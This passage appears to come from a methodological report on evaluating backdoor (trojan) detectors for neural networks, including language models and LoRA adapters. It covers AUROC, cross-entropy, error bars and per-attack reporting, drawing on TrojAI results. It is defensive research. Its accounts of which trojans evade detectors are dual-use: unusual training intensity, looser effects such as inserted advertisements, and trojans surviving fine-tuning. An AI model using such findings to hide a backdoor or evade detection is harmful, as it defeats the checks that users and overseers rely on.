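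On TrojAI's sixteenth round, which used reinforcement-learning agents, Huster and colleagues' main detector had an AUROC of 0.89 and a cross-entropy of 0.69. It ranked 89% of the pairs of clean and trojaned models correctly, but its cross-entropy was no better than that of a constant answer of 0.5. If the scores of clean and trojaned models followed two bell curves of equal width, a perfectly calibrated detector with the same AUROC would have a cross-entropy of about 0.42. The best entry in TrojAI's first round had an AUROC of 0.97 and a cross-entropy of 0.225 on the holdout models. The same calculation gives 0.22, so its calibration was about as good as it could be. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the February 2021 team with an AUROC of 0.902 had a cross-entropy well below what it would predict.

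The AUROC and cross-entropy for round 16 aren't enough to tell what was wrong with the probabilities. Every score may have been too close to 0.5, or most may have been good with a few confident mistakes. The first problem calls for stretching the scores away from 0.5, and the second for clipping them so that none is too close to 0 or 1. Telling which problem occurred requires the individual scores. One could, for example, take the models that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and check what share of them was trojaned. A published test should therefore include the score and label of every model.

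Round 13, an object-detection round, is a stronger case for keeping cross-entropy. The same detector's cross-entropy was 1.14, far worse than 0.693, so it must have been confident about many of its wrong answers. Its AUROC of 0.52 would by itself have suggested harmless random guessing. A version that did not subtract the weights of the public source model was about equally uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.55, but its cross-entropy was only 0.71, so a user would have been much safer with it. Huster and colleagues had tuned the detector's one adjustable setting to minimise cross-entropy on held-out training models, but this evidently did not keep it calibrated in a round whose test models differed from the training models.

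Both measures can give the same score to detectors that differ in ways that matter a great deal in use. Suppose two detectors are tested on 50 trojaned and 50 clean models. Detector A recognises 40 of the trojaned models with certainty and gives the same lower score to the other ten and all the clean ones. Detector B recognises 40 of the clean models with certainty and gives the same higher score to the other ten and all the trojaned ones. A has 40 × 50 = 2,000 wins and 10 × 50 = 500 ties, so its AUROC is (2,000 + 250) / 2,500 = 0.90. B has the same AUROC, by the same calculation with clean and trojaned models exchanged. If both are well calibrated, both also have a cross-entropy of 0.27.

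Detector A finds 80% of the trojans with no false alarms. Detector B can't flag any trojaned model without also flagging ten clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. If its user allows a false-alarm rate of only 1% and picks models at random from the flagged group until reaching that limit, the expected detection rate is 5%. Someone who screens thousands of mostly clean models would want detector A, while detector B would suit someone who mainly wants to be sure certain models are safe. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 50% or 90%, at which nobody would use a detector. The detection rate at a low false-alarm rate has to be reported separately, and it depends on the threshold.

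Since each measure misses something, it makes sense to report both. Reese and colleagues did this in their own analysis, even after the leaderboard had switched to AUROC, and only studied detectors that passed a minimum on each. In a pilot study of programs that distinguish human writing from AI-generated text, NIST (2025) also combined a ranking measure, AUROC, with a measure for probabilities, the Brier score.

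### Error bars on cross-entropy

A test set is a sample of the models that the testers could have made, and another sample from the same process would give a somewhat different score. For an average such as cross-entropy, the usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual models' losses divided by √n, where n is the number of models in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score in tests of language models. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

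In the eight-model example, the cross-entropy losses have a standard deviation of 0.46, so the standard error is 0.46 / √8 = 0.16. The 95% interval, about 0.19 to 0.83, includes both TrojAI's pass mark and the score for always answering 0.5, so the test provides almost no information about the detector.

NIST gave error bars for the first round's holdout results. The best entry, from the team IceTorch, had a cross-entropy of 0.225 with a 95% confidence value of 0.098. If that is the margin on each side, the interval would run from 0.127 to 0.323, entirely below the pass mark. The third entry, from the team Perspecta, had a cross-entropy of 0.281 with a confidence value of 0.117. Its interval would reach 0.398, so its true score could be above the pass mark.

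To tell whether IceTorch's detector was really better than Perspecta's, one needs the margin of error on the difference of 0.056 between their scores. If the two teams had used separate sets of models, that margin would be √(0.098² + 0.117²) = 0.15, and the difference would be well within chance. But they used the same 100 models, and models that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores for each item and then calculating the standard error of those differences. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two detectors' scores, the margin would shrink to about 0.11, which is still too large to show which detector was better. The correlation would have to be almost 0.9 for the margin to fall below 0.056. NIST published only the averages, which aren't enough to calculate the real margin.

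These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. They work poorly if one value dominates. When the clean model in the example gets 0.9999, the cross-entropy is 1.51 with a margin of 2.17, so the interval includes negative values, which cross-entropy can't take. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and most of TrojAI's test sets are around or below that size. Miller's advice is a reasonable start for rounds with several hundred models, but it can be badly misleading with a dozen.

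### Error bars on AUROC

The columns that NIST describes for its leaderboard include a confidence interval for cross-entropy but none for AUROC, so readers have to work one out for themselves. The 2,500 pairs from 50 trojaned and 50 clean models are not 2,500 separate pieces of evidence, because every model appears in 50 of them. One clean model with a very high score loses 50 pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that takes this into account:

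SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_T − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_T × n_C) },

where A is the AUROC. Q₁ is the probability that two random trojaned models both outrank the same random clean one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random trojaned model outranks two random clean ones. Both can be estimated from the scores. If only the AUROC is known, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

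These are exact for one shape of distribution. Hanley and McNeil compared several other shapes and found that the standard error hardly changed. For an AUROC above about 0.8, the approximation tends to overestimate the standard error slightly, which is safer than underestimating it.

For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With six models of each kind, as in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, the formula becomes

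SE = √{ [0.09 + 5 × 0.008 + 5 × 0.043] / 36 } = 0.10.

The following table also gives the result for larger test sets. The first round had 50 models of each kind, and the February 2021 round had 144.

| Models of each kind | Standard error | 95% interval, symmetric | 95% interval, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 144 | 0.019 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
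| 250 | 0.014 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

The symmetric interval for six models of each kind goes above 1, the maximum AUROC. The last column avoids this by calculating the interval for the logit of A, ln(A / (1 − A)), which can take any value, and converting the ends back to AUROCs. The two methods give similar intervals with 50 or more models of each kind, but with six the lower end drops from 0.71 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

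Hanley and McNeil calculate how many independent pairs would give the same standard error, and distrust the symmetric interval if fewer than five of those pairs would be in the wrong order. For an AUROC of 0.90, 50 trojaned and 50 clean models are equivalent to about 87 independent pairs, with nearly nine in the wrong order, so the interval passes. Six of each are equivalent to only about nine pairs, with one in the wrong order, so it fails. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores, found that intervals based on the bell curve worked reasonably well with ten borrowers who had defaulted but not necessarily with five. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found logit intervals accurate in simulations with as few as 63 cases in total. A test with 12 models has far fewer, so even the interval from 0.52 to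 0.99 is only a rough indication.

The same study helps testers decide how many models to train. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.90 and the testers want an 80% chance that the lower end of the interval will be above 0.85, they need about 412 models, half of them trojaned. Only four of TrojAI's test sets were that large, according to the numbers Reese and colleagues list, and one of those was the sentiment round with the contaminated clean models. Comparing two detectors can take even more models. According to Hanley and McNeil, an 80% chance of telling an AUROC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 requires 176 cases of each kind for each detector, if the detectors are tested on different cases. Running both on the same models usually reduces the number, for the reason Miller gives.

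### Perfect scores

Neither kind of interval works for a detector with an AUROC of exactly 1, because the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty, and the logit is infinite. This problem arises in practice. Four teams had perfect scores on the 12 test models of April 2024.

A perfect ranking of 12 models is good evidence that a detector is not guessing, but much weaker evidence of how good it is. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 models come first, so a random ranking has a 1 in 924 chance of putting the six trojaned models on top. Suppose the team set its threshold in advance and the detector flagged all six trojaned models. If its true detection rate is d, the chance of six hits is d⁶. Setting d⁶ = 0.05 gives d = 0.61. A detector that misses 39% of trojans would therefore still flag all six in about one test in 20, so the result shows only,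 with 95% one-sided confidence, that the detection rate is above about 61%. By the same calculation, if the detector raises no false alarms on six clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

The lower limit on the detection rate rises slowly as tests get larger. It is 86% with 20 hits out of 20 and 94% with 50 out of 50. To show a detection rate above 95%, a detector has to find 59 trojans without a miss, and to show one above 99%, it has to find 299. If a report gives separate results for each kind of attack, these numbers apply to each kind separately.

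### Models that share a source

All of these calculations assume that the models are independent. Test questions for language models often aren't, because several may refer to the same passage. When Miller allowed for this in a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was three times the naive one. The correction takes every pair of questions on the same passage, multiplies their deviations from the average, and adds up the products. If the detector or model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

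Networks fine-tuned from the same public model also have similar weights, so a detector that misjudges one of them may well misjudge the others. Suppose a test has 100 models, ten from each of ten sources, and the detector's losses on two models from the same source have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average loss is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the models were independent, and the standard error is about 1.9 times as large. The 100 models give an average only as precise as about 27 independent ones would. A tester who wants a narrower interval would gain more from ten new sources than from another hundred models based on the old ones.

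If all the models have one source, the correction can't be calculated, because it requires comparing sources. According to NIST, the 12 test models of April 2024 were all versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. If they are treated as independent samples of what fine-tuning can do to that model, the interval applies to other versions of Llama 2 that the testers might have made in the same way. The round provides only one example for judging language models in general. NIST similarly warns that the scores and confidence intervals across its leaderboard apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate how good a detector is in general.

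## Choosing the attacks and reporting results for each

AUROC and cross-entropy do not distinguish between kinds of trojan, but a detector may find one kind nearly every time and another hardly ever. Its overall score then depends on how many of each kind the testers included. Testers therefore need to choose the attacks deliberately and report a separate result for each attack family, a group of trojans that share a kind of trigger, effect or method of insertion.

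### How trojans differ

Reese and colleagues describe the properties that TrojAI's testers varied in the rounds on images:

| Property | Variants |
|---|---|
| Form of the trigger | A polygon, plain or textured, or a filter over the whole image, such as a sepia tone |
| Classes affected | Every class, or one source class |
| Conditions | None, or the trigger works only in one place or in one colour |
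| Number of triggers in a model | One to four |
| Effect on an object detector | A wrong label, a deleted box, an extra box or a moved box |
| Reach of that effect | Only the object with the trigger, or all objects of its class |

A trigger that affects only one source class takes more work to search for. In a network with 20 classes, a search for a trigger that sends every image to the same class has 20 possible targets to try. If the trigger turns one class into one other class, there are 20 × 19 = 380 combinations. To create triggers limited to one source class, TrojAI's testers also put the polygon on training images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so the network learned to react to the polygon only on images of the source class. Conditions on place and colour also add to the work, since a polygon may work only at the bottom left of a traffic sign, or only if it is red.

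A trojan can affect an object detector in ways that it can't affect an image classifier. In one of TrojAI's examples, a model draws a box around every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. A program that searches for patterns that change a label could miss this trojan, because no label changes.

Text and reinforcement-learning models need different triggers from image models. TrojAI's text triggers were characters, words or phrases inserted into the input, and the testers didn't try any equivalent of a filter over a whole image. They found that random words made precise triggers but were easy to notice, while common phrases were harder to notice but could appear by accident. In one reinforcement-learning round, an agent had to navigate a grid without stepping into lava. The trigger was five lava squares arranged in a cross, a pattern that could also occur naturally, and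 it made a trojaned agent walk into the lava.

Attacks also differ in how the trojan is inserted. The testers usually changed the labels of the poisoned training examples, but in several malware rounds they put the trigger only into harmless files and left the labels correct, which is known as a clean-label attack. Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly, without further training.

One trojan can belong to several of these groups, for example a filter that affects a single class in a model with two triggers. Before running any detector, the tester should define families that don't overlap, so that each trojaned model counts once.

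### The overall AUROC is a weighted average

If all the families share one set of clean models, the overall AUROC follows exactly from the AUROCs of the families. Let family k have n_k of the n_T trojaned models, and let A_k be its AUROC against the n_C clean models. The family takes part in n_k × n_C pairs and wins A_k × n_k × n_C of them, counting a tie as half a win. Adding up the wins of all K families and dividing by the total number of pairs, n_T × n_C, gives

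AUROC = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + … + n_K A_K) / n_T.

If all attack families are compared with the same clean models, the overall AUROC is the average of the families' AUROCs, weighted by each family's share of the trojaned models. The overall detection rate is the same kind of average if the threshold is the same for all families. Averaging AUROCs calculated separately for each architecture does not generally give the overall AUROC, because each architecture has its own clean models, and the overall AUROC also compares trojaned models of one architecture with clean models of another.

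In a hypothetical test, 80% of the trojaned models have easy trojans, on which a detector has an AUROC of 0.99, and 20% have hard ones, on which it has an AUROC of 0.55. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.90. With the shares reversed, the same detector has an overall AUROC of 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64. In both cases, it is close to guessing on the hard trojans.

The mix can also change which of two detectors scores higher. A second detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on both families would score lower than the first on the easy mix and higher on the hard one. The two would tie if about 68% of the trojans were easy.

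While preparing TrojAI's round on Android malware detectors, the testers tried existing methods for detecting trojans. The most successful, which used the models' gradients, had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on an attack called Combined Greedy. If all the attacks shared the same clean models, Combined Greedy made up at most about a third of the trojaned models, because with a larger share the overall AUROC would have been below 0.87 even if the method had detected every other attack perfectly. If its share was exactly a third, the average AUROC for the other attacks was 0.995.

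No choice of weights suits every user. Even if every attack family gets the same weight, the overall score depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. Splitting polygon triggers into red, green and blue families would triple their weight relative to any other family.

Reporting only the worst family's result avoids the choice of weights but tends to make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector finds 90% of trojans on average in each of ten families, and the test has 20 models per family. In about three out of four such tests, the detector will score 80% or lower on at least one family by chance. Reporting the result and number of models for every family lets readers apply their own weights and see how uncertain each result is.

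### Which trojans TrojAI's detectors missed

To find out which properties of a model affected the detectors, Reese and colleagues trained a decision tree for each good detector to reproduce that detector's right and wrong answers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the model under test, such as whether it has more than 15 classes. The researchers then calculated a Shapley value for each property, which is the average change in the tree's prediction when that property is added to those already in use, across every possible order of adding them.

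The trees matched the detectors closely, with an F1 score of 95% or more in most rounds. (Here, F1 combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.) But if a detector is right on 85% of the models and a right answer counts as positive, a tree that predicts "right" every time already has an F1 of 92%, so a score of 95% is less impressive than it looks. The trees could also grow to any depth, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns in the data. The detectors' accuracy on each group of models, which Reese and colleagues also give for most rounds, is therefore safer evidence than the Shapley values.

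In the image round of September 2022, the detectors' accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned models without a filter trigger than on those with one. This may be surprising, because many trigger searches assume that the trigger is a compact patch, whereas a filter changes the whole image. Reese and colleagues suggest that such a change is a poor way to evade detection because it is less subtle than a small local one. A tester who had included only filters, thinking them the hardest case, would have overestimated these detectors' accuracy.

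In the object-detection round of August 2022, the detectors judged 67% of the models with misclassification triggers correctly, compared with about 93% of the trojaned models with other effects, a gap of 26 points. The gap falls to 22 points when the comparison is with all models without misclassification triggers (89%), because that group includes the clean models, of which the detectors judged about 87% correctly. The 93% and 87% are calculated from the counts and accuracies that Reese and colleagues list for other properties.

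The same calculation works for two rounds on text models, where the gaps are larger still:

| Round | Kind of trojan | Models (approx.) | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, finding names in text | A kind of word trigger, "word1" | 48 | 47% |
| | Character trigger | 48 | 78% |
| | All others | 96 | 91% |
| January 2022, several text tasks | Phrases in models that find names | 17 | 32% |
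| | Phrases in models that judge sentiment | 24 | 66% |
| | All others | 160 | 90% |
| August 2022, object detection | Misclassification | 36 | 67% |
| | Other effects | 36 | 93% |

In January 2022 the detectors correctly identified about 82% of the trojaned models overall, but they missed one kind of trojan two times out of three. These figures count a score above 0.5 as "trojaned", so the misses may be partly due to the threshold rather than the ranking.

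The published margins of error are too narrow. For the misclassification triggers, Reese and colleagues give 67% plus or minus 1.8 points, based on 2,519 judgements. But those came from 70 detectors, many of them versions of one another, judging only 36 models. If all the detectors had agreed on every model, the margin would be about 15 points. The true margin is between 1.8 and 15 points. Even on the most pessimistic assumption, the gap of 26 points is larger than chance would normally produce.

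Results from one round often don't hold in another. "Word1" triggers were the hardest to detect in May 2021, but in the question-answering round that September, the detectors did better on models with word triggers (91%) than on those with phrase triggers (77%). In the August 2023 question-answering round, the trigger's configuration made no noticeable difference. In February 2021, one team's detectors were sensitive to whether a model had a single trigger, but in September 2022 the number of triggers had no effect.

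Some of the reported effects are unusable. Reese and colleagues found that in February 2021 the share of poisoned training images mattered, but they describe the direction of the effect inconsistently. They also conclude that in August 2022 large triggers were easier to detect, although their figures show higher accuracy for small ones.

The choice of detectors also affects which trojans seem hard. In the object-detection round of February 2023, only one team's detectors were good enough for the analysis, and hardly any property of the trigger affected them. When the researchers lowered the threshold to include two weaker teams, those teams' detectors were about three times as sensitive to the models' properties and had more trouble with polygon triggers. A list of hard attacks from one study therefore may not apply to a new detection method.

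This selection also leaves out the hardest cases. After detectors had done well on language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies, TrojAI's testers trained trojans with a looser effect. Such a model might answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product, often one that did not appear in its training data. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, all the detectors had an AUROC below 0.6, and Reese and colleagues did not analyse that round because the detectors were too unreliable. Other things may also have changed since the earlier round, so the failure can't be attributed to the new effect alone.

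### Trojans trained with unusual intensity

Two trojans with the same trigger and effect can differ in how strongly training has embedded them in the model. Benchmarks usually use training settings from ordinary ranges that reliably produce a working trojan. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors that do well on such models also find trojans trained more or less intensely than usual.

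They first ran three detectors on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them trojaned. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers, and the third is a meta-classifier that uses statistics of the models' weights.

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Trojaned models found |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

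With 70 trojaned models, the 95% interval on the detection rate is about 71% to 89% for PICCOLO and 57% to 78% for the other two, so the test doesn't clearly show which detector finds the most trojans. DBS clearly does worst on clean models, with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

Yan and colleagues then trained their own trojaned models on two datasets, one of film reviews and one of hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. With two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, they had 18 comparisons for each change in training intensity. Less intense and more intense training each made the trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18. PICCOLO did worse on the less intensely trained models, and the other two detectors did worse on the more intensely trained ones. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell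 from 100% to 0%.

Twelve out of 18 could be chance, since a fair coin tossed 18 times gives at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. But the count understates the effect because some results could hardly have got worse. For example, PICCOLO found almost none of the trojans in the film-review models even after ordinary training. A fall from 100% to 0% is also much too large to be chance. All the models were RoBERTa-base, so the size of the effect on other architectures is unknown.

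The experiment measured detection only on trojaned models, so it provides no false-alarm rates. A detector that flagged every model would have scored 100% throughout, so a high score in this part of the study is not evidence of a good detector. Changes in scores across the three intensities are still informative, because each detector was tested at all of them.

Even with ordinary settings, results differed widely between datasets and triggers, and rare words were generally the easiest to detect. The TrojAI round had 197 different trigger phrases, but phrases with a similar effect and similar training add little variety. An attacker could choose an unusual intensity to evade detection. A trojan in a real model may also differ from the benchmark simply because its maker never saw the benchmark's settings.

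### Which attacks researchers test

Most researchers test defences against few attacks, and many of those are old. *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge), a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. The researchers typically used one to five attacks. The most common were BadNets, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues from 2017, and Blended, from the same year, which mixes a faint pattern into the image. The newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. These figures are only a rough guide to tests of whole-model detectors, because the papers cover every kind of defence, including cleaning the training data and removing trojans.

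In their review, Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks for diversity rather than number. Different attacks should be hard to notice in different places, such as the image, the network's internal activations or its weights. Ten attacks that all add a small visible patch would test much the same thing. They also recommend including simple attacks, because a defence that copes with difficult attacks may still fail on simple ones. With one defence that filters training data, BadNets, a simple attack, still succeeded 93.8% of the time on models trained on CIFAR-100 photographs.

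One experiment tested three detectors that all search for triggers or related weaknesses. They detected BadNets in several kinds of network but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On handwritten digits, Narcissus and another attack rarely worked, so a low detection rate there does not reflect a weakness in the detectors. Reports should therefore give the attack success rate beside the detection rate for each attack family.

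Experiments should also be repeated. When Abad and colleagues ran one BadNets set-up ten times, the attack's success rate after the defence varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Testing only one or two models per attack would not reveal this variation.

Some detector papers from 2026 use far more attacks. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on more than 6,000 trojaned and 700 clean image classifiers, covering 21 types of attack and 14 architectures. The overall detection rate was 99.03% and the false-alarm rate was 2.11%. An average this high leaves little room for a weak result on any one attack, but it doesn't rule one out. At that rate, the detector misses about 58 of every 6,000 trojaned models. If the 21 attacks were equally common, each would account for about 286 models, and if all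 the misses came from one attack, the detection rate for that attack would be only 80%. The rate could be even lower for a rarer attack.

A related detector, DFBScanner, inspects only the weights and biases of a network's final layer. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report a detection rate of 97.17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.95% (two clean models) on a subset of 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models. On the main benchmark of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, the detection rate was almost the same, 97.22%, but the false-alarm rate was 4.19% (16 clean models).

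The benchmark's mix of models raises DFBScanner's overall detection rate somewhat. Traffic-sign classifiers make up 60% of the trojaned models, and DFBScanner detected 98% of them. It detected 90% of the trojaned networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, but these are only 14% of the trojaned models. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, it found all the trojans in ResNet-18 but only 66% of those in a small convolutional network. This weakest group has 100 models, about 2% of the benchmark, so missing all of them would have lowered the overall rate by only about 1.5 points.

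Patch attacks vary in how hard they are to detect. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues varied the patch's appearance and position. DFBScanner found all 32 trojans in ResNet-18 but only eight of 32 in the small convolutional network. A result for "BadNets" on one architecture with one white square is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles patches in general.

The paper also shows how a detector built for one family of attacks can perform on a wider mix. Neural Cleanse, a trigger search from 2019, did well on BadNets but failed on more complex attacks. Yu and colleagues give its overall detection rate as 45%, although their figures for the four datasets work out to 58%. Either way, testing it only on patch attacks would have overstated its detection rate on the whole set.

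### A results table

The following table shows one way to report a test, using invented numbers. The test has 100 trojaned models in four families and 100 clean models that all the families share. The tester fixed the threshold in advance.

| Family | Trojaned models | Mean attack success rate | Flagged | Detection rate (95% interval) | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, every class | 40 | 99% | 38 | 95% (83–99%) | 0.98 (0.91–1.00) |
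| Patch, one source class | 20 | 97% | 15 | 75% (53–89%) | 0.90 (0.76–0.96) |
| Filter | 20 | 98% | 19 | 95% (76–99%) | 0.97 (0.84–1.00) |
| Patch that works in one place only | 20 | 96% | 9 | 45% (26–66%) | 0.72 (0.57–0.83) |
| All trojaned models | 100 | 98% | 81 | 81% (72–87%) | 0.91 (0.86–0.94) |

The detector also flagged four of the 100 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 4% with an interval of 2% to 10%. The intervals for the rates are Wilson intervals, which never go below 0% or above 100%. Those for AUROC are calculated on the logit scale from Hanley and McNeil's standard error.

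The overall AUROC of 0.91 is the weighted average 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.72. On its own, this figure would make the detector look good even though it misses more than half of the patches that work in one place only. That weakness is too large to be chance. But the difference between 15 and 19 hits out of 20 could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that filters are easier to detect than patches with one source class.

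The families share their clean models, so their AUROCs are not independent, and one clean model with a very high score would lower all four. To compare two families, the tester should recalculate the difference between their AUROCs on many random resamples of the models, using the same clean models for both families each time, rather than check whether the two intervals overlap.

The table also shows where more models would help most. Narrowing the interval for the weakest family to about ten points on either side would take roughly 95 models instead of 20. Adding 75 models to that family alone would also give it more weight in the overall AUROC, which would fall from 0.91 to 0.83 if the results for each family stayed the same. The tester should keep the original weights for the overall figure or state the new ones.

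## Testing on threats the detector was not built for

Even a separate result for each attack family covers only attacks that the detector's developers had examples of. An attacker may use something else, so testers also need models that differ from the ones available during development. The difference can be small or large:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual models | Another batch with the same kinds of patch | The detector did not just memorise its training models |
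| The trigger, from a known family | A heart-shaped patch after square ones | Detection does not depend on particular patterns |
| A whole attack family | Colour filters after patches only | This family leaves traces similar to those of the known ones |
| The architecture or task | A MobileNet after ResNets only | The traces are not peculiar to one kind of network |
| An attack unknown to the detector's authors | A trojan invented after they finished | They did not design the detector around this attack |

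The order is approximate. A detector can cope with a new attack and still fail on an old one in a new architecture.

### New models from the same recipe

In the easiest test, the testers make one batch of models and split it at random. Reese and colleagues looked for overfitting in this setting, using TrojAI's February 2021 image round. They ran the submitted detectors on the round's training, test and holdout models and plotted the cross-entropy of several teams' successive submissions.

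The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, which suggests overfitting. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it was the first to reach the pass mark. Another team's last submission changed in the same way. Anyone judging by training scores alone would have rejected both improvements.

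Reese and colleagues also looked for signs that the teams had overfitted the test set through their repeated submissions. They found that the detectors did not do significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models.

That rules out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true AUROC of 0.90. With 144 clean and 144 trojaned models, the standard error of each score is 0.019. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 0.035 too high on average. But versions of one detector make many of the same mistakes, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the excess would be only 0.016. The difference between a test score and a holdout score has a standard error of 0.027, so an excess of 0.016 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

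A detector can get a perfect score on new models made the same way as its training models without being tested on any new attack. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for LoRA adapters, which people share online to customise language models. The detector takes four weight matrices from one layer of the adapter and calculates five statistics for each, such as the share of the matrix's strength that lies in its largest component. Logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is trojaned. The researchers built separate detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each from 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters in its test set.

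Both sets of adapters contained the same two attacks, one triggered by the rare character string "cf" and the other by the phrase "Important update:". The researchers poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples in both sets. For each trigger, a detector found all 25 trojans, so its detection rate on that trigger is probably above 89%. The researchers call the method "trigger-agnostic" because it runs without knowing the trigger. That is an advantage, but it does not show that the method would find trojans with other triggers.

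The method may fail on other kinds of trojan because it relies on the idea that a simple link between a trigger and a reply concentrates the change to the weights in one component. A trojan with a looser effect, such as the invented advertisements in TrojAI's October 2024 round, may spread the change more widely. The results also depend on the layer, and all the adapters in the main test changed layer 21. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried other layers, their combined measure of separation between clean and trojaned adapters, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. They leave other attacks and larger differences between training and test adapters to future work.

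### Training on randomly varied attacks

Developers can prepare a detector for unknown attacks by training it on a wide variety of known ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, did this with a meta-classifier called MNTD. They generated trojans at random from the formula

x′ = (1 − m)x + m[(1 − α)t + αx],

which they applied to every pixel. Here x is the pixel's original value, t is the trigger's value at that point, and m is 1 inside the trigger and 0 outside it. The transparency α determines how much of the original image shows through. For a pixel with x = 0.2 and t = 1, an opaque trigger (α = 0) gives 1, while a faint one (α = 0.9) gives 0.28.

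The program drew a new trigger shape, position, pattern and transparency for each trojaned training network, along with a target class and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. About 80% of the image triggers were patches of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, and the rest covered the whole image. The researchers trained 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean networks for each task, using only 2% of the original training data.

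MNTD feeds a network ten inputs and collects the outputs, without using the network's weights. For a network with ten classes, this gives 100 numbers, which a small classifier turns into a score. The ten inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the classifier so that clean and trojaned networks respond to them differently.

Xu and colleagues then tested MNTD on trojans that the random generator could not have produced. These are the AUROCs for networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs:

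| What was new | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the models: patches | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Only the models: whole-image patterns | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Trigger shape (five shapes, such as a heart) | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Effect: each class becomes the next one | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Insertion: editing the weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Insertion: a trojan that survives later fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.93 |

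MNTD did about as well on the new trojans as on the familiar kinds. Training on trojaned examples helped a lot. A version trained only on clean networks had an AUROC of 0.62 on digit classifiers with patches and did no better than guessing on those with edited weights.

Some of the new trojans were still close to the training data. The heart and the other shapes changed far more pixels than a 5 × 5 patch but fewer than a trigger covering the whole image, so they lay between two kinds that MNTD had trained on. The trojans with a new effect mostly used the same sort of patch as before. An attack that slightly warps the image would be a harder test, because the formula can't produce it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't cover every trojan and suggest adding new kinds to the generator as they appear, which would help only after somebody had discovered them.

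### Leaving out one family at a time

A tester with several attack families can withhold each in turn:

1. Divide the trojaned models into families before running any detector, and keep close relatives together.
2. Set aside all the models of one family, along with some of the clean models.
3. Build the detector from the remaining models, including its features, settings and threshold.
4. Freeze the detector and run it once on the models set aside.
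5. As a control, build a second detector that also trains on half of the withheld family. Give it the same total number of training models, and compare the two detectors on the other half.
6. Start again from the beginning with the next family.

Step 6 produces a different detector for each family, and the detectors' scores may not be on the same scale. The tester should therefore calculate a separate AUROC for each family rather than pool the scores.

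The control in step 5 shows how much of a poor result comes from the attack being new. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.72 on a withheld family. If the control scores 0.95, the detector needs examples of that family. If the control scores 0.74, the family is hard for this method, and more examples would hardly help.

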